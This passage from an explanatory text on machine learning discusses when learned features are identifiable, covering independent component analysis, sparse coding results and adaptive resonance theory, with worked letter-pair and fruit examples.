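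The result applies only in part to competitive networks, as an example with the letter pairs AA, AB, BA and BB shows. If the four pairs are equally common, the first letter is independent of the second. It is also independent of whether the two letters match, since half the pairs that begin with A match, and so do half of those that begin with B. Independence alone therefore gives no reason to prefer "second letter" to "both letters the same".

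Rumelhart and Zipser's units measure similarity by overlap, so a single layer of them can't group letter pairs by whether both letters are the same, although the theorem leaves that grouping open. Overlap doesn't favor the first letter over the second, so which one the units group by still depends on the seed.

Competitive networks are also meant to find a different kind of structure, which is separate clumps in the data. If the data contain such clumps, the gaps between them are a property of the data and remain when the axes are rotated. The theorem doesn't rule out finding these clumps, but the designer still has to choose the coding in which they appear.

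### Assumptions that make features recoverable

Features are identifiable if the data and the stated assumptions allow only one set of them. Mathematicians usually ignore differences in order and scale, because it doesn't matter which unit comes first or whether a unit measures size in inches or centimetres.

One set of assumptions comes from independent component analysis. In 1994, Pierre Comon showed that independent sources are identifiable if the data are weighted sums of them and no more than one follows a bell curve. For example, if two sources each range evenly from −1 to 1, the points fill a square. When a point's coordinate along one diagonal is at its limit of 1.41, its coordinate along the other must be 0, so the diagonal coordinates are not independent and the method can reject them. Locatello's proof avoids this dependence by bending the axes as well as rotating them, which Comon's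 assumption of weighted sums rules out.

Sparsity also distinguishes one set of features from another. Suppose only one of two features is active at a time, and the inputs include (3, 0) and (0, 2). On the original axes, each input needs one active unit. On axes rotated by 45 degrees, (3, 0) becomes (2.12, 2.12) and needs two. A network with a single winner could rebuild the inputs exactly only on the original axes. In 2015, Hillar and Sommer proved a more general result for data made by adding up a few directions from a larger list. The directions can be identified if different sparse combinations always give different results and there are enough varied examples.

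This theorem is the best theoretical support for k-winner autoencoders, but it depends on a language model's activations being sparse sums of fixed directions. It may not apply if a concept forms a curve or always occurs with another concept. The theorem also describes a perfect solution, which training may not reach. In Korznikov's artificial data, training failed to find the rarer directions.

Later researchers have looked for assumptions that work when the factors combine in more complicated ways:

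- Khemakhem and colleagues showed in 2020 that factors can be identifiable if their distributions change with something else that the researcher observes, such as the time or a class label.
- Locatello and colleagues showed the same year that pairs of images can be enough if the two images in each pair differ in only some of their factors. Nobody has to say which factors those are.
- Klindt and colleagues used a similar idea for video in 2021, assuming that most factors barely change from one frame to the next and that a few change a lot.
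- Horan, Richardson and Weiss showed in 2021 that unlabelled data can suffice if small changes in the factors produce equally small changes in the data, and the factors don't follow bell curves.

The first of these methods may use labels, while the pairs and the video frames give the network information that a shuffled set of images lacks. The last assumption needs no extra information, but it may be false. For example, moving a small black dot by its own width changes as many pixels as moving it across the picture. A designer can sometimes test an assumption on data with known factors, but passing that test does not guarantee that the assumption holds for new data.

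### An assumption that the designer can set

Adaptive resonance theory (ART), which Grossberg introduced in 1976, makes one of these assumptions explicit. In simple competitive learning, some unit has to win, however poor the match. In an ART network, the winner must also match the input well enough, and the designer sets the standard with a number called the vigilance. Gail Carpenter and Grossberg published a version for binary inputs in 1987. In a simplified form, it calculates

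choice = (lines on in both the input and the prototype) / (α + lines on in the prototype)

match = (lines on in both the input and the prototype) / (lines on in the input)

where α is a small positive number. The network tries the unit with the highest choice value first. If its match is at least as high as the vigilance, the unit accepts the input, and its prototype keeps only the lines that are also on in the input. If the match is too low, the network tries the next unit. When every unit already in use has failed, an unused unit takes the input as its prototype.

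Suppose one unit in the fruit network has learnt cherries, 1100, and the next input is a grapefruit, 0110, which is round and yellow. One of the grapefruit's two active lines is also active for cherries, so the match is 1/2.

| Vigilance | What happens to the grapefruit | Prototypes afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | The cherry unit accepts it | 0100 |
| 0.6 | The cherry unit rejects it and a new unit takes it | 1100 and 0110 |

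A vigilance setting replaces the fixed number of groups, although the designer still limits the total number of units. At a vigilance of 0.4, the network has a single unit for round things, while at 0.6 it keeps the two fruits apart. The input and the learning rule are the same in both cases, so the designer has decided how broad the groups should be without naming any of them.

These prototypes are easier to read than averages. With this rule, a prototype contains exactly the lines that were on in every input the unit has accepted, so 0100 means that everything in the group was round. But a single mistake can permanently remove a feature. If someone forgets to record that one cherry is red, its input is 0100. The match with 1100 is 1/1, so the cherry unit accepts it even at the highest vigilance of 1, and its prototype loses "red". Vigilance doesn't prevent this because it limits only how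 many of the input's lines the prototype may lack.

The order of the inputs can also determine what the units mean. If a new network with the vigilance at 0.4 sees a cherry, a grapefruit and then a banana (0011), the cherry and the grapefruit share a unit, whose prototype becomes 0100. The banana has no active lines in common with that prototype, so it gets a new unit. If the network sees the same fruit in the opposite order, the banana and the grapefruit share a unit with the prototype 0010, and the cherry gets its own.

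The first network has a unit for round things and the second has a unit for yellow things. Presenting the fruit again, in any order, changes neither network, because each input goes back to the unit that accepted it and the prototypes lose no more lines. Both units are readable and describe their fruit correctly. A designer who trained only one network would have no sign that the other grouping was possible, so designers have to repeat the training with the inputs in different orders.
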